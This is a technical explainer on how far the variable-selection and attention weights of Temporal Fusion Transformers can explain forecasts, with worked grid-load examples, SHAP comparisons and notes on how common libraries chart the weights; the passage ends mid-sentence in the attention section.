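# Built-in variable selection and attention as explanations of forecasting models, and their limits in operational use

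## Forecasting models, their inputs and the meaning of explanation

A forecasting model estimates the future values of a series of measurements, such as electricity use, shop sales or hospital admissions, from the series' past values and other relevant data. Neural networks often do this more accurately than older statistical methods, but they compute each forecast from many interacting learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a forecast directly from those numbers. Some designs therefore also output a set of weights meant to show which inputs and past time steps the network used, and how much. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best known of these designs, the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT). Its users commonly treat the weights as an explanation of the forecast. Whether this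 is justified depends on how the network computes the weights and on what counts as an explanation.

### A grid operator's forecast

Suppose that every midnight a grid operator forecasts its region's electrical load for each of the next 24 hours. It needs these forecasts to balance supply and demand and to spot congestion early. Its model takes four inputs: the load in past hours, the hour of the day, a temperature forecast, and a holiday flag that equals 1 on public holidays and 0 otherwise.

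A real case comes close to this. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, forecast the load of TransnetBW, the company that runs the high-voltage grid in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, where load peaks at roughly 14 gigawatts (GW). They used past load, temperature, solar irradiance and a holiday flag. Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecasting model, missed the true load by 156 megawatts (MW) on average with all of these inputs and by 214 MW with past load alone, so the additional inputs clearly carry information. (The weather data were reconstructions made afterwards. With real weather forecasts the errors would be larger.)

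The look-back window is the stretch of past data that the model reads to make one forecast, and the horizon is how far ahead the forecast reaches. The same word, horizon, also serves for a single step within that range, such as "the forecast at horizon 6". In their own electricity test, Lim and colleagues used a window of 168 hours, one week, and a horizon of 24 hours, and the operator here does the same. Inputs differ in where along this time line they have values:

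| Input | Kind | Where it has values |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the region | static | one value that never changes |
| Past load | observed | look-back window only |
| Hour of day, holiday flag | known | look-back window and horizon |
| Temperature forecast | treated as known | look-back window and horizon |

The static row matters only if one model serves several regions. The temperature row is a simplification, because at midnight the operator has only a forecast of the next day's temperature, which the model treats as given. Any error in that forecast carries over into the load forecast, and the weight on the temperature input does not show it.

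In symbols, the model computes

$$\hat{y}(q,t,\tau) = f_q\left(\tau,\; y_{t-k:t},\; z_{t-k:t},\; x_{t-k:t+\tau},\; s\right)$$

where $t$ is the present hour, $\tau$ the number of hours ahead, $k$ the length of the window, $y$ the load, $z$ any other observed inputs, $x$ the known inputs and $s$ the static ones. The letter $q$ stands for a quantile.

A quantile forecast gives a level that the load should stay below with a stated frequency. For $q = 0.9$, the load should stay below it nine times out of ten, which is the sort of figure an operator wants when deciding how much reserve to hold. To train a model for this, one penalises errors unequally. With true load $y$ and forecast $\hat{y}$, the quantile loss is

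$$QL(y,\hat{y},q) = q\,\max(0,\,y-\hat{y}) + (1-q)\,\max(0,\,\hat{y}-y)$$

If the model forecasts a 0.9 quantile of 10 GW, the loss is 0.9 when the load is 11 GW and 0.1 when it is 9 GW. Forecasting too low therefore gives nine times the loss of forecasting too high by the same amount, and training pushes the forecast up until the load exceeds it about one time in ten. At $q = 0.5$ the two losses are equal, so training moves the forecast towards the median. TFT forecasts the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles together and is trained to minimise the sum of their losses over all hours of the horizon.

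### Softmax and gates

Two small operations produce nearly all the weights that people read as explanations. Softmax turns a list of scores $a_1,\dots,a_n$ into positive shares that sum to 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{a_j}}$$

If the network scores past load at 2, hour of day at 1 and temperature at 0, the shares come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the shares must sum to 1, one input's share can fall merely because another's score rose. If there is only one input, its share is always 1. In the electricity test of Lim and colleagues, the customer's identity was the only static input, so its share was 1.000 regardless of how much the identity mattered.

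A gate scales a signal $v$ by a learned number $g$, usually between 0 and 1:

$$\text{output} = g\,v, \qquad g = \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

With this formula, $g$ can approach 0 but never reach it, so a little of the signal always passes and later layers can amplify it. A hard gate is exactly 0 or 1. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses hard gates in its forecaster so that a closed gate completely removes the piece of data behind it. TFT's gates and softmax shares are both soft.

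### What an explanation can be

A built-in explanation consists of quantities that the model computed while producing the forecast. For a forecast for noon on 1 May, a public holiday, one such quantity might be a share of 0.4 for the holiday flag. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to the finished model, such as withholding the flag, running the model again and recording how much the forecast changes. Post-hoc explanations work on almost any model but require running it on altered inputs, whereas a built-in explanation needs no extra computation.

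Either kind can be local, about one forecast, or global, about the model's behaviour over a whole data set. The TransnetBW study has both. Globally, past load made up 89% of the total importance for Chronos-2, and the holiday flag (which there also marked Sundays) made up 4.5%. But the flag matters a great deal on a few days. On Thursday 1 May 2025 it lowered the forecast, and on 2 May it raised the forecast again, countering the effect of the previous day's low load. An operator who had seen only the global figure might well have dropped the input.

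In research on language models, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates an explanation's plausibility, how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. Suppose an explanation of a load forecast for a freezing January morning gives half the weight to the temperature forecast. A control-room engineer would accept it. But the model may have already picked up the cold spell from the last few days of load, and would have forecast almost the same without the temperature input. The explanation would then be plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If a model has learned some quirk of its training data, an explanation that shows this accurately may look absurd, yet it is the one the operator most needs to see.

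Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from this that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. People's approval measures only plausibility. This applies to the TransnetBW study, where Hertel and colleagues were reassured by explanations that agreed with domain knowledge. The agreement is evidence in the model's favour if the explanations are faithful, but it cannot establish that they are. Better evidence of their faithfulness is that they were produced by rerunning the model with inputs withheld.

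Jacovi and Goldberg wrote that "inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise" and asked that built-in explanations face the same tests as post-hoc methods. They expected no method to pass perfectly and proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. Forecasting researchers have been slow to adopt this approach. In July 2026, Zheng and colleagues observed that researchers judge interpretable forecasters, including TFT, mainly by forecasting error and rarely test the explanations systematically.

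### SHAP values

The post-hoc method that energy researchers use most is SHAP, according to Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Start from a base value, the forecast one would expect with no inputs known. Reveal the inputs one by one and note how far each moves the forecast. The movement depends on the order, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. For an input $i$ out of a set $V$ of $n$ inputs this amounts to

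$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq V\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where $f(S)$ is the expected forecast when the model has only the inputs in $S$.

In an example with invented numbers, a model has two inputs, a temperature forecast and a holiday flag, and its base value for noon is 9.0 GW. The model gives 10.0 GW with only the temperature forecast (a cold day), 7.5 GW with only the holiday flag, and 8.0 GW with both.

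| Order | Temperature adds | Holiday flag adds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Holiday flag first | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +0.75 | −1.75 |

The values have signs and units, and they add up: 9.0 + 0.75 − 1.75 = 8.0 GW. A softmax share has none of these properties. A share of 0.7 for the holiday flag would not show whether the flag raised or lowered the forecast, or by how many gigawatts. In the 2025 paper, Hertel and colleagues made this their main criticism of TFT's selection weights.

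SHAP also has drawbacks. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the usual procedure fills the gap with values drawn from other days. If it draws each value independently, it can produce a Monday midnight followed by a Friday noon, or 30°C in winter, and the model's response to such data may be arbitrary. SHAP can also require a very large number of runs. In a week-ahead setup with 2,184 separate input values, a standard sampling method would need about 4.4 million model runs for one explanation, according to the 2025 paper. The later TransnetBW study sorted the inputs into seven groups (four stretches of past load and three other inputs), which left 2⁷ = 128 combinations and took Chronos-2 about five seconds. Chronos-2 can run with inputs missing, so the study needed no filler values. However, grouping makes the explanation coarser, since a whole day of load gets a single SHAP value.

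### From RETAIN to TFT

An early example of built-in explanation in sequence models comes from medicine. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) aimed to predict heart failure from patients' records and show doctors which visits and diagnoses counted. The standard tool was a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries a running summary, the hidden state, that mixes all the inputs together. RETAIN uses recurrent networks only to produce weights. Each visit $j$ gets a softmax share $\alpha_j$ and a vector $\beta_j$ that scales the parts of the visit's representation, which is a linear function of the recorded codes. The score behind the prediction can therefore be split exactly into a signed contribution from every code at every visit. RETAIN predicted about as well as an ordinary recurrent network (0.8705 against 0.8706 on a standard measure of ranking accuracy).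 For one patient, old skin complaints contributed little and recent heart problems a lot. When Choi and colleagues added two heart medications to the record, these contributed negatively. However, the split treats the weights as fixed, although they also depend on the codes.

In *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*, Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019) argued that weights computed from hidden states that mix variables give a biased picture of single variables, and they included RETAIN's contributions in this criticism. Their network, a variant of the long short-term memory (LSTM) recurrent network, keeps a separate hidden state for each variable. It first weighs the time steps within each variable, then the variables themselves. They also retrained models on only the half of the variables that each ranked highest and compared the errors, a test few others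 ran at the time. On air-pollution data from Beijing, the error of the better version of their network barely changed (24.3 to 24.1), while RETAIN's rose from 31.1 to 49.3. This is decent evidence that their network's ranking finds useful variables, but it does not show that the weights explain any particular forecast.

Lim and colleagues pointed out that both models forecast a single step ahead and that their users had interpreted the weights one case at a time. They designed TFT to forecast the whole horizon, handle all three kinds of input, and produce weights that users could also aggregate over a data set.

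Lim and colleagues also gave reasons for not simply applying SHAP or LIME to a black box. LIME is a post-hoc method that fits a small linear model to the large model's behaviour around one input. They argued that both methods, in their usual form, ignore the order of time, because LIME builds its small models separately for each data point and SHAP treats the values at neighbouring time steps as independent. Load at 08:00 and load at 09:00 rise and fall together, so a method that varies one without the other will explain the forecast badly. Ordinary attention can single out an hour but not a variable within that hour. Arik and Pfister (2021) made the same case two years later in *Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*.

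The objection to SHAP was sound for the methods of 2019 but has weakened since. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) extended SHAP to sequences, with separate values for variables, time steps and single cells of the input, and the grouping in the TransnetBW study keeps neighbouring hours together. The objection still applies in part, since *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) found that post-hoc methods often ignore dependence over time and do not distinguish between horizons. But a flaw in post-hoc methods is not evidence for built-in weights as explanations. Lim and colleagues measured forecasting error and then displayed the weights, without comparing them with post-hoc methods.

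Accuracy is a weaker reason to choose TFT now than in 2019, when it beat every other model it was compared with. In 2025, Hertel and colleagues forecast TransnetBW load a week ahead and measured a typical error of 391 MW for TFT and 263 MW for a plain Transformer, a network built around attention.

TFT first turns every input into a vector of the same length. Encoders for the static inputs produce context that later parts use. Variable selection networks then weigh the inputs against each other at each time step, and an LSTM processes the result across the look-back window and the forecast horizon. Another layer adds static context again, and attention then weighs and combines the time steps. After one more processing layer, a final linear step produces the quantiles. Gates around most of these parts let training nearly switch off what a data set does not need. The explanations come from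 variable selection and attention, which both occur before the quantiles separate. All three quantiles therefore share the same selection and attention weights, so these weights cannot show an operator why the 0.9 quantile jumped while the median did not change.

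## How gated variable selection weighs the inputs

TFT contains three variable selection networks: one for the static inputs, one for the inputs in the look-back window, and one for the known inputs over the horizon. Each network gives every variable a weight at each time step, processes the variables separately, and takes the weighted sum of the results. The rest of the model receives a single vector per time step, however many inputs the operator supplies. The importance charts that TFT users publish summarize these weights.

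### From inputs to a weighted sum

For each hour in the look-back window, the grid operator's model receives inputs in different forms, since load is a quantity and the holiday flag is a category. TFT turns each input into a vector of $d$ numbers, called its embedding. It maps a continuous value $x$ to $x\,w + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned vectors. For a categorical variable, it looks up a learned vector for each category. Lim and colleagues used $d = 160$ in their electricity test. We write $\xi_t^{(j)}$ for the embedding of variable $j$ at time $t$, and $\Xi_t$ for the embeddings of all $m$ variables at that time placed end to end.

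Most of the processing from here on happens in a building block called the gated residual network (GRN). It takes a main input $a$ and an optional context vector $c$:

$$\eta_2 = \mathrm{ELU}(W_2 a + W_3 c + b_2)$$

$$\eta_1 = W_1 \eta_2 + b_1$$

$$\mathrm{GLU}(\eta_1) = \sigma(W_4\eta_1 + b_4)\odot(W_5\eta_1 + b_5)$$

$$\mathrm{GRN}(a,c) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\bigl(a + \mathrm{GLU}(\eta_1)\bigr)$$

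The matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ are learned. ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged and maps negative ones to between −1 and 0, which makes the block non-linear. The third line, the gated linear unit (GLU), applies two linear transformations to $\eta_1$, turns one result into gates between 0 and 1, and multiplies the other by these gates component by component ($\odot$). If the gates are close to 0, they remove almost all of the non-linear part, and the GRN returns little more than a normalised copy of $a$.

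Lim and colleagues added the gates because nobody knows in advance how much non-linear processing a data set needs, and small or noisy data sets often do better with less. They tested this by replacing every GLU with an ordinary layer. The change raised the P90 loss (the quantile loss for the 0.9 quantile, relative to the size of the series) by 1.9% on average over four data sets and by 4.1% on the smallest, a collection of stock-market volatility series.

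Layer normalisation, the last step of the GRN, subtracts the mean of a vector's components and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each component by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Several of the problems below depend on this step.

To obtain the weights, TFT feeds all the embeddings into one GRN that has $m$ outputs, a score for each variable, and applies softmax:

$$v_t = \mathrm{Softmax}\bigl(\mathrm{GRN}_v(\Xi_t, c_s)\bigr)$$

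The context $c_s$ comes from the static inputs, so the same temperature can receive more weight in a region with many electric heaters than in a region with few. The network for the static inputs doesn't use this context. With the scores 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier softmax example, past load gets a weight of 0.665, hour of day 0.245 and temperature 0.090.

Separately, each variable passes through a GRN of its own, which TFT applies unchanged at every time step:

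$$\tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)} = \mathrm{GRN}_j\bigl(\xi_t^{(j)}\bigr)$$

The output of the selection network is the weighted sum

$$\tilde{\xi}_t = \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_t^{(j)}\,\tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$$

If each vector has only two numbers, the processed load might be $(1.0, -0.5)$, the hour of day $(-0.4, 1.2)$ and the temperature $(2.0, 0.6)$. The weighted sum is then about $(0.75, 0.02)$. Temperature has the smallest weight, 0.090, but contributes 0.18 to the sum's first number, while hour of day, with almost three times the weight, contributes −0.10.

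The word "gated" can mislead, because the published weights come from the softmax. The GLU gates act on single components inside a GRN, and their values are not published. Neither the softmax nor the gates output exactly zero, so TFT never fully removes an input.

### How the weights become an importance chart

For a single forecast in the electricity test, TFT computes weights for four variables at each of 168 past hours, for three variables at each of 24 future hours, and for one static variable. That makes 745 weights, too many to read. Lim and colleagues therefore collected the weights of each variable over the whole test set and reported the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. For electricity these were:

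| Network | Input | 10th | 50th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | Hour of day | 0.437 | 0.462 | 0.473 |
| Past | Power usage | 0.342 | 0.359 | 0.366 |
| Past | Day of week | 0.078 | 0.099 | 0.151 |
| Past | Time index | 0.066 | 0.077 | 0.092 |
| Future | Hour of day | 0.718 | 0.738 | 0.739 |
| Future | Time index | 0.114 | 0.137 | 0.155 |
| Future | Day of week | 0.109 | 0.124 | 0.166 |
| Static | Customer identity | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

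The time index counts the hours since the first observation. Hour of day gets more weight than power usage even in the network that weighs past inputs, and Lim and colleagues linked this to the strong daily rhythm of electricity use.

Their retail test, on grocery sales in Ecuador, had many more inputs. Among the static inputs, the item number had the highest median weight (0.230), followed by the store number (0.161) and the product class (0.156). Among the past inputs, past sales had the highest weight (0.324). Among the future inputs, national holidays (0.220) and promotions (0.170) had the highest weights, and Lim and colleagues found this consistent with periods of higher spending. Overall, they concluded that TFT picks out a subset of inputs that intuitively matter.

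The percentiles show whether a weight changes from case to case. In a test on road traffic, the future hour of day had a weight of 0.781 at all three percentiles, so its weight was practically fixed. On the volatility data, the weight ranged from 0.069 to 0.913 for the future day of the month and from 0.008 to 0.713 for the month. The median for the month was only 0.055, so a chart of medians would make the month look negligible, although it had most of the weight in at least a tenth of cases.

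To test whether forecasts improve when the weights can vary, Lim and colleagues replaced the softmax weights with trained coefficients that stay the same for every forecast, kept the separate GRN for each variable, and retrained the model. P90 loss rose by 4.1% on average. It rose by 2.6% when they removed the static context, and by more than 6% when they replaced either the LSTM or the attention weights. They did not retune the reduced models, so some of each increase may come from settings that suited the full model better.

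The benefit was largest for electricity, which is slightly odd because the electricity weights barely change between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The weights may help in a few unusual cases outside that range, or they may make training easier. The experiment measured accuracy, so it supports using variable selection in a forecasting model, but the weights can improve forecasts and still give a misleading ranking of the inputs.

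### Consequences of the softmax

A weight has no sign or unit because it only scales a vector in the weighted sum. Whether that vector raises or lowers the forecast depends on its direction and on how the later layers process it.

Because the weights sum to 1, a variable that is weighed alone always gets a weight of 1, as the customer identity did in the electricity test. The future input also got a weight of 1 in *Spatially-Enhanced Temporal Fusion Transformer* (2025), which presents a version of TFT for simulating physical systems, because the test systems had only one input signal.

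The weights sum to 1 even when none of the variables is useful. If a model forecasts from the calendar of the coming day and ignores the look-back window, the weights in the past network still sum to 1 at every past hour, and the chart for that network still shows a ranking. The weights of 0.738 for the future hour of day and 0.359 for past power usage are therefore shares of two different totals, and TFT has no number that measures how much each total matters. They don't show that the hour of day matters twice as much as past power usage. Power usage cannot appear in the future network at all, because its future values are not yet known.

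Hertel and colleagues encountered this problem with the TransnetBW data. Load ranked first in TFT's chart of past inputs, while hour of day, temperature and day of week ranked highest in its chart of future inputs, and they described the relationship between the two sets as unclear. A grid operator would want to know whether tomorrow's temperature forecast matters more than yesterday's load, but cannot tell from these charts.

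A smaller complication is that layer normalisation rescales the scores to the same spread at every time step before it applies the learned gains. Scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 before normalisation therefore give nearly the same weights as scores of 2, 1 and 0. A clear ranking at a particular hour may come from very small differences between the scores before normalisation.

### Duplicated and correlated inputs

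Suppose the operator's database delivers the same temperature forecast twice, under two names, and the model processes both copies identically into a vector $u$. Their part of the weighted sum is

$$v_1 u + v_2 u = (v_1 + v_2)\,u$$

Only the copies' total weight affects the forecast. If the total is 0.6, the forecast is exactly the same whether the two copies have weights of 0.3 each or 0.54 and 0.06.

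TFT can produce any such split, because layer normalisation adds a learned offset to each score. Say both copies have the score $a$. Add $\ln(2p)$ to one score and $\ln(2(1-p))$ to the other, where $p$ is any number between 0 and 1. Then

$$e^{a+\ln 2p} + e^{a+\ln 2(1-p)} = 2p\,e^a + 2(1-p)\,e^a = 2e^a$$

The copies' total weight and the weights of all other variables stay the same, but the first copy now has the fraction $p$ of the total. For $p = 0.9$, the offsets are +0.59 and −1.61. Every value of $p$ gives the same forecasts and therefore the same loss, so the data cannot determine $p$. Which copy looks important depends on the random starting values and the path training took.

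Exact copies are rare in practice, but inputs that determine other inputs are common. In the retail test, the item number determines the product's class, its family and whether it is perishable, and the store number determines the store's city, state, type and cluster. Going by median weights, these seven inputs received about 60% of the static weight, even though the item and store numbers already determine them. They may still have made learning easier, for instance by letting the model treat similar products alike. But the product class's weight of 0.156 does not measure the importance of information that only the class provides.

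Rasiya Koya and Roy (2025) drew conclusions from such a split in *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation*. They trained TFT to simulate river flow in 531 American catchments, using 15 daily weather inputs: precipitation, solar radiation, vapour pressure and two temperatures, each from three data products called Daymet, Maurer and NLDAS. The three products estimate the same weather, so their series are very similar. Precipitation received the most weight, and among the precipitation inputs Daymet came first, then Maurer, then NLDAS. Rasiya Koya and Roy took this ranking as a sign that Daymet's precipitation data are more reliable. For solar radiation, where NLDAS had the most weight, they inferred the opposite order of reliability.

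They may be right. The products are not identical, so one can be more useful for prediction than another. But where inputs are nearly interchangeable, that advantage is small, and another training run could rank them differently with almost the same accuracy. Rasiya Koya and Roy had already trained ten TFTs from different random starting points, so it would take little extra work to compare the weights of all ten and see whether Daymet always comes first. Training a separate model on each product would test the quality of the data more directly.

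The same caution applies to their explanation that temperature gets low weights because solar radiation measures energy more directly. Radiation and temperature rise and fall together over the year, and Hertel and colleagues wrote that a model trained on all the inputs may rely on arbitrary combinations of correlated ones.

Adding up the weights of related inputs is a partial remedy, because a group's total does not change when weight shifts among its members. *OmniTFT* (2025), a version of TFT for intensive-care patients, similarly sums the weights within three broad groups of inputs during training, out of concern that many correlated channels "diffuse temporal selection weight". For the river model, one would add the precipitation weights for Daymet, Maurer and NLDAS and report a single figure for precipitation. That figure would not show which of the three has the best data.

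### Vector size and inputs that barely change

In the weighted sum, a weight of 0.7 on a vector of length 1 has the same effect as a weight of 0.35 on a vector of length 2 pointing in the same direction. Rescaling the vectors can therefore reverse the ranking of the inputs by weight without changing the forecasts. Suppose a model has two inputs whose weights are always 0.7 and 0.3. Doubling the first vector, shrinking the second to about 46% of its length, and changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.65 leaves both products unchanged ($0.35 \times 2 = 0.7$ and $0.65 \times 0.46 \approx 0.3$), so the rescaled model makes the same forecasts as the original for all input values. Judged by the weights, the first input looks more than twice as important as the second in the original model but only about half as important in the rescaled one.

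This can happen even though each variable's own GRN ends with layer normalisation. The normalising step gives all vectors about the same length, but the layer then applies learned gains and offsets, and each variable has its own set. Training can make one variable's vectors twice as long as another's by doubling these numbers.

Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector would correct for this and is easy to do, but the result still doesn't measure influence. The LSTM may respond much more strongly to some directions than to others, so even a long vector has no effect if it points in a direction that later layers don't use.

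An input can also receive a large weight when its vector barely changes. It then adds a nearly constant amount to the sum, as a learned offset could. The published tables contain likely examples, because the test sets were short. Lim and colleagues tested the electricity model on the seven days after the training period. In that week the time index moved by only about 3% of the range it had covered in the preceding eight months. Its median weight in the future network is still 0.137, higher than that of day of week, which took every possible value that week. The time index may have shifted the general level of the forecasts, but it can hardly explain why Tuesday's forecast differed from Sunday's.

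The retail results are similar. According to Lim and colleagues' description of the data split, the test forecasts covered 30 days, roughly January 2016. The month was therefore almost constant over the horizon, yet its median weight was 0.155. National holidays ranked first at 0.220, although the period contained hardly any holidays besides New Year's Day. On nearly all of those days the input's value was "no holiday", with the same embedding each time. The high median therefore describes how the model treats the holiday input on ordinary days, and it is poor evidence that holidays had the greatest influence on sales forecasts. Testing that would require looking at the input's weights on actual holidays, or changing the holiday flag and measuring how far the forecast moves.

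The short test periods also limit what an operator can learn from the electricity chart, which summarises a week in late summer. A model could weigh its inputs quite differently in a January cold spell or over Christmas.

### Influence without weight

An input can also affect the forecast through the weights of other inputs, because the network computes all the scores from all the embeddings together. If input $k$ changes slightly, the weighted sum changes by

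$$\frac{\partial \tilde{\xi}_t}{\partial x_k} = v_t^{(k)}\,\frac{\partial \tilde{\xi}_t^{(k)}}{\partial x_k} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial v_t^{(j)}}{\partial x_k}\,\tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$$

The first term is the direct effect, which disappears as the weight of $k$ goes to zero. The second term, the effect on the weights, can remain large.

A holiday flag is a good candidate for this role. In the invented example below, each processed vector is a single number: 2 for past load, −1 for hour of day and 0 for the flag.

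| | Weight of load | Weight of hour | Weight of flag | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Holiday | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | −0.09 |

The flag alone causes the change from 0.81 to −0.09, by shifting weight from load to hour of day, even though its own weight is 0.01 on both days. An engineer who removed it because of that low weight would make holiday forecasts worse.

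Static inputs work this way by design. Besides $c_s$, TFT derives three context vectors from them, which set the LSTM's starting state and feed into a later layer. The static chart shows only how TFT divides the weight among the static inputs before it derives these vectors.

Indirect influence makes low weights hard to interpret. In the retail test, day of week had a median weight of 0.007 in the past network, the lowest of the eleven inputs there, and 0.065 in the future network. Both weights seem low for supermarket sales, and the chart is consistent with two explanations. The model may have learned the weekly pattern from past sales, so that day of week added little, or day of week may have mattered a good deal by changing the other weights.

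### What the weights are still good for

These objections matter most when analysts treat the weights as the final explanation of a forecast, and less when they use the weights only to decide what to investigate and then run a separate check.

The weights can help find data errors, for example. If the weight of the temperature input drops from 0.20 to 0.02 after the monthly retraining, someone should check the temperature feed. A surprisingly high weight is also worth checking, since the column may contain information from after the forecast was due, such as a temperature forecast that somebody later overwrote with measurements. But steady weights do not prove that the data are sound, because a model can keep giving a large weight to a frozen sensor's constant reading.

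In the river study, forecasting error was much stronger evidence of a data problem than the weights were. Rasiya Koya and Roy retrained their models for the American catchments with weather inputs and catchment descriptions from another dataset, Caravan. TFT's median score fell from 0.82 to 0.56 on a common accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. The median score of an LSTM without variable selection fell by about as much, to 0.54. They attributed the drop to the poorer quality of Caravan's weather data, which other hydrologists had also reported.

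Modellers can use the weights to choose candidates for pruning. They remove an input with a low weight, retrain the model and compare the errors, as Guo and colleagues did with the lower-ranked half of their variables. The decision depends on the retrained model's error, so a wrong ranking wastes some computing time but does little other harm. Two precautions follow from the equations. Correlated inputs need testing as a group as well as individually, because three copies of an important series may each fall below the threshold. The comparison should also include separate errors for the days on which an input ought to matter, since a holiday flag that improves forecasts for ten days a year barely changes the annual average error.

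The weights are most often used to check a model against domain knowledge, but this use proves the least. In the river model, precipitation had the highest weight among the weather inputs, and the soil's maximum water content had the highest among the static ones. Rasiya Koya and Roy took the precipitation result as confirmation that TFT had learned something in line with hydrology, since precipitation is the only water entering a catchment. Such agreement shows only that the explanation is plausible, although a model that gave precipitation almost no weight would have deserved an investigation. A ranking that surprises experts is usually more informative, provided that they test it instead of inventing a reason for it.

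### Charts from common software

Many people run TFT from an open-source library whose charts differ from those in the original paper. According to *Source code for pytorch_forecasting.models.temporal_fusion_transformer._tft*, PyTorch Forecasting's charting functions average each variable's weight over the time steps of a forecast, add up the results over all forecasts and rescale them to percentages. The user gets separate bar charts for static, past and future inputs. Each bar shows a mean without percentiles, so a variable that always has a weight of 0.3 looks the same as one that alternates between 0 and 0.6.

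Neither the mean weight nor its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles work well for rare events. If a holiday flag has a weight of 0.05 on 355 days of the year and 0.60 on ten holidays, its mean weight is 0.065. All three percentiles are 0.05, because the holidays make up less than 3% of the year. Plotting the weight by date would show the higher values on holidays.

PyTorch Forecasting also changes the network itself. For categorical inputs, it skips the original's separate processing of each variable, treating that step as redundant. By default, it first represents each continuous input as a vector of eight numbers, then stretches that vector to full length by interpolation. Users can make the past and future networks share their processing of each variable. These changes may well not hurt accuracy, but they alter the vectors that the weights multiply, so two implementations could produce different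 importance charts from the same data.

Darts, another Python library, adopted its TFT components from PyTorch Forecasting and made further changes. It treats each component of an input as a separate variable. Darts users often encode the month or hour as a sine and a cosine, so that December lies next to January, and the reader then has to add two bars to get the weight of that input. TFT also needs at least one known future input. For users who have none, Darts can generate a relative index that numbers the time steps. This index appears in the chart among the real inputs, and if it is the only future input, it gets 100% of the future weight.

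The more serious difference is in the data behind the chart. The Darts explainer makes a single forecast for each series and averages the weights over its time steps. If the user trained on one series and does not supply another, the explainer forecasts from the end of the training series. The grid operator's chart would describe a single day and leave out the rest of the year, but it might look just like the charts in the original paper. The operator can avoid this by running the explainer on many stretches of recent data and comparing the results.

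A third library, NeuralForecast, reports more detail. Its documentation page, Nixtla's *TFT*, shows how to plot the weights hour by hour and how to multiply the past weights by the attention each hour receives. The multiplication addresses a problem with ordinary averages, which count every hour equally, however little the forecast uses it. But it assumes that attention to an hour is attention to that hour's inputs, and by the time TFT computes attention, the LSTM has already mixed in information from earlier hours.

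## How attention weighs past time steps

Variable selection gives TFT one vector per hour, and the LSTM adds context from earlier hours to each vector. For every hour of the forecast, attention then gives each earlier hour a weight and passes on the weighted sum of their vectors. Users plot these weights to show which parts of the past week a forecast drew on.

### Queries, keys and values

Attention works like a table lookup that returns a weighted average of all the entries instead of the single matching one. Learned matrices turn the vector at each time step into a query, a key and a value. The network compares the query of one time step with the keys of others to compute a weight for each, then uses those weights to average the values.

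To forecast the load for 08:00 tomorrow, the network takes the dot product of the query at that hour with the key of every earlier hour. The dot product is large when the two vectors point in a similar direction. The network divides each result by the square root of $d_{attn}$, the number of components in a key, so that longer vectors do not produce more extreme scores. Softmax turns the scores into weights:

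$$A(Q,K) = \mathrm{Softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_{attn}}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = A(Q,K)\,V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of the time steps. In an invented example with a query of $(2, 0)$ and only three past hours, the calculation runs as follows:

| Past hour | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 today | (1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.58 | 9 |
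| 20:00 today | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.28 | 8 |
| 03:00 today | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.14 | 6 |

The output is 0.58 × 9 + 0.28 × 8 + 0.14 × 6, or about 8.3. In TFT the values are vectors, and later layers turn their weighted sum into a load forecast.

The causal mask sets the weight of every time step later than the one being forecast to zero. The forecast for the sixth hour can therefore use only the look-back window, the first five hours of the horizon and the sixth hour itself. In the electricity model, the first forecast hour has 169 weights and the last has 192, for a total of 4,332 in a one-day forecast.

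### One weight per time step

Transformers usually run several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices for queries, keys and values, so one head can learn to pick out the same hour yesterday while another picks out the same hour last week. A final matrix combines their outputs.

Attention weights are hard to summarise across heads when each head has its own value matrix. Suppose there are two past hours and two heads, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in the first head and 0.2 and 0.8 in the second. Averaged across the heads, each hour has a weight of 0.5. But if the value matrices produce 1 for each hour in the first head and 10 for each hour in the second, the first hour contributes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 to the output and the second contributes 0.2 + 8 = 8.2, or about 75% of the total.

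Lim and colleagues solved this by giving all heads the same value matrix $W_V$ and averaging their outputs. With $m_H$ heads, the attention layer computes
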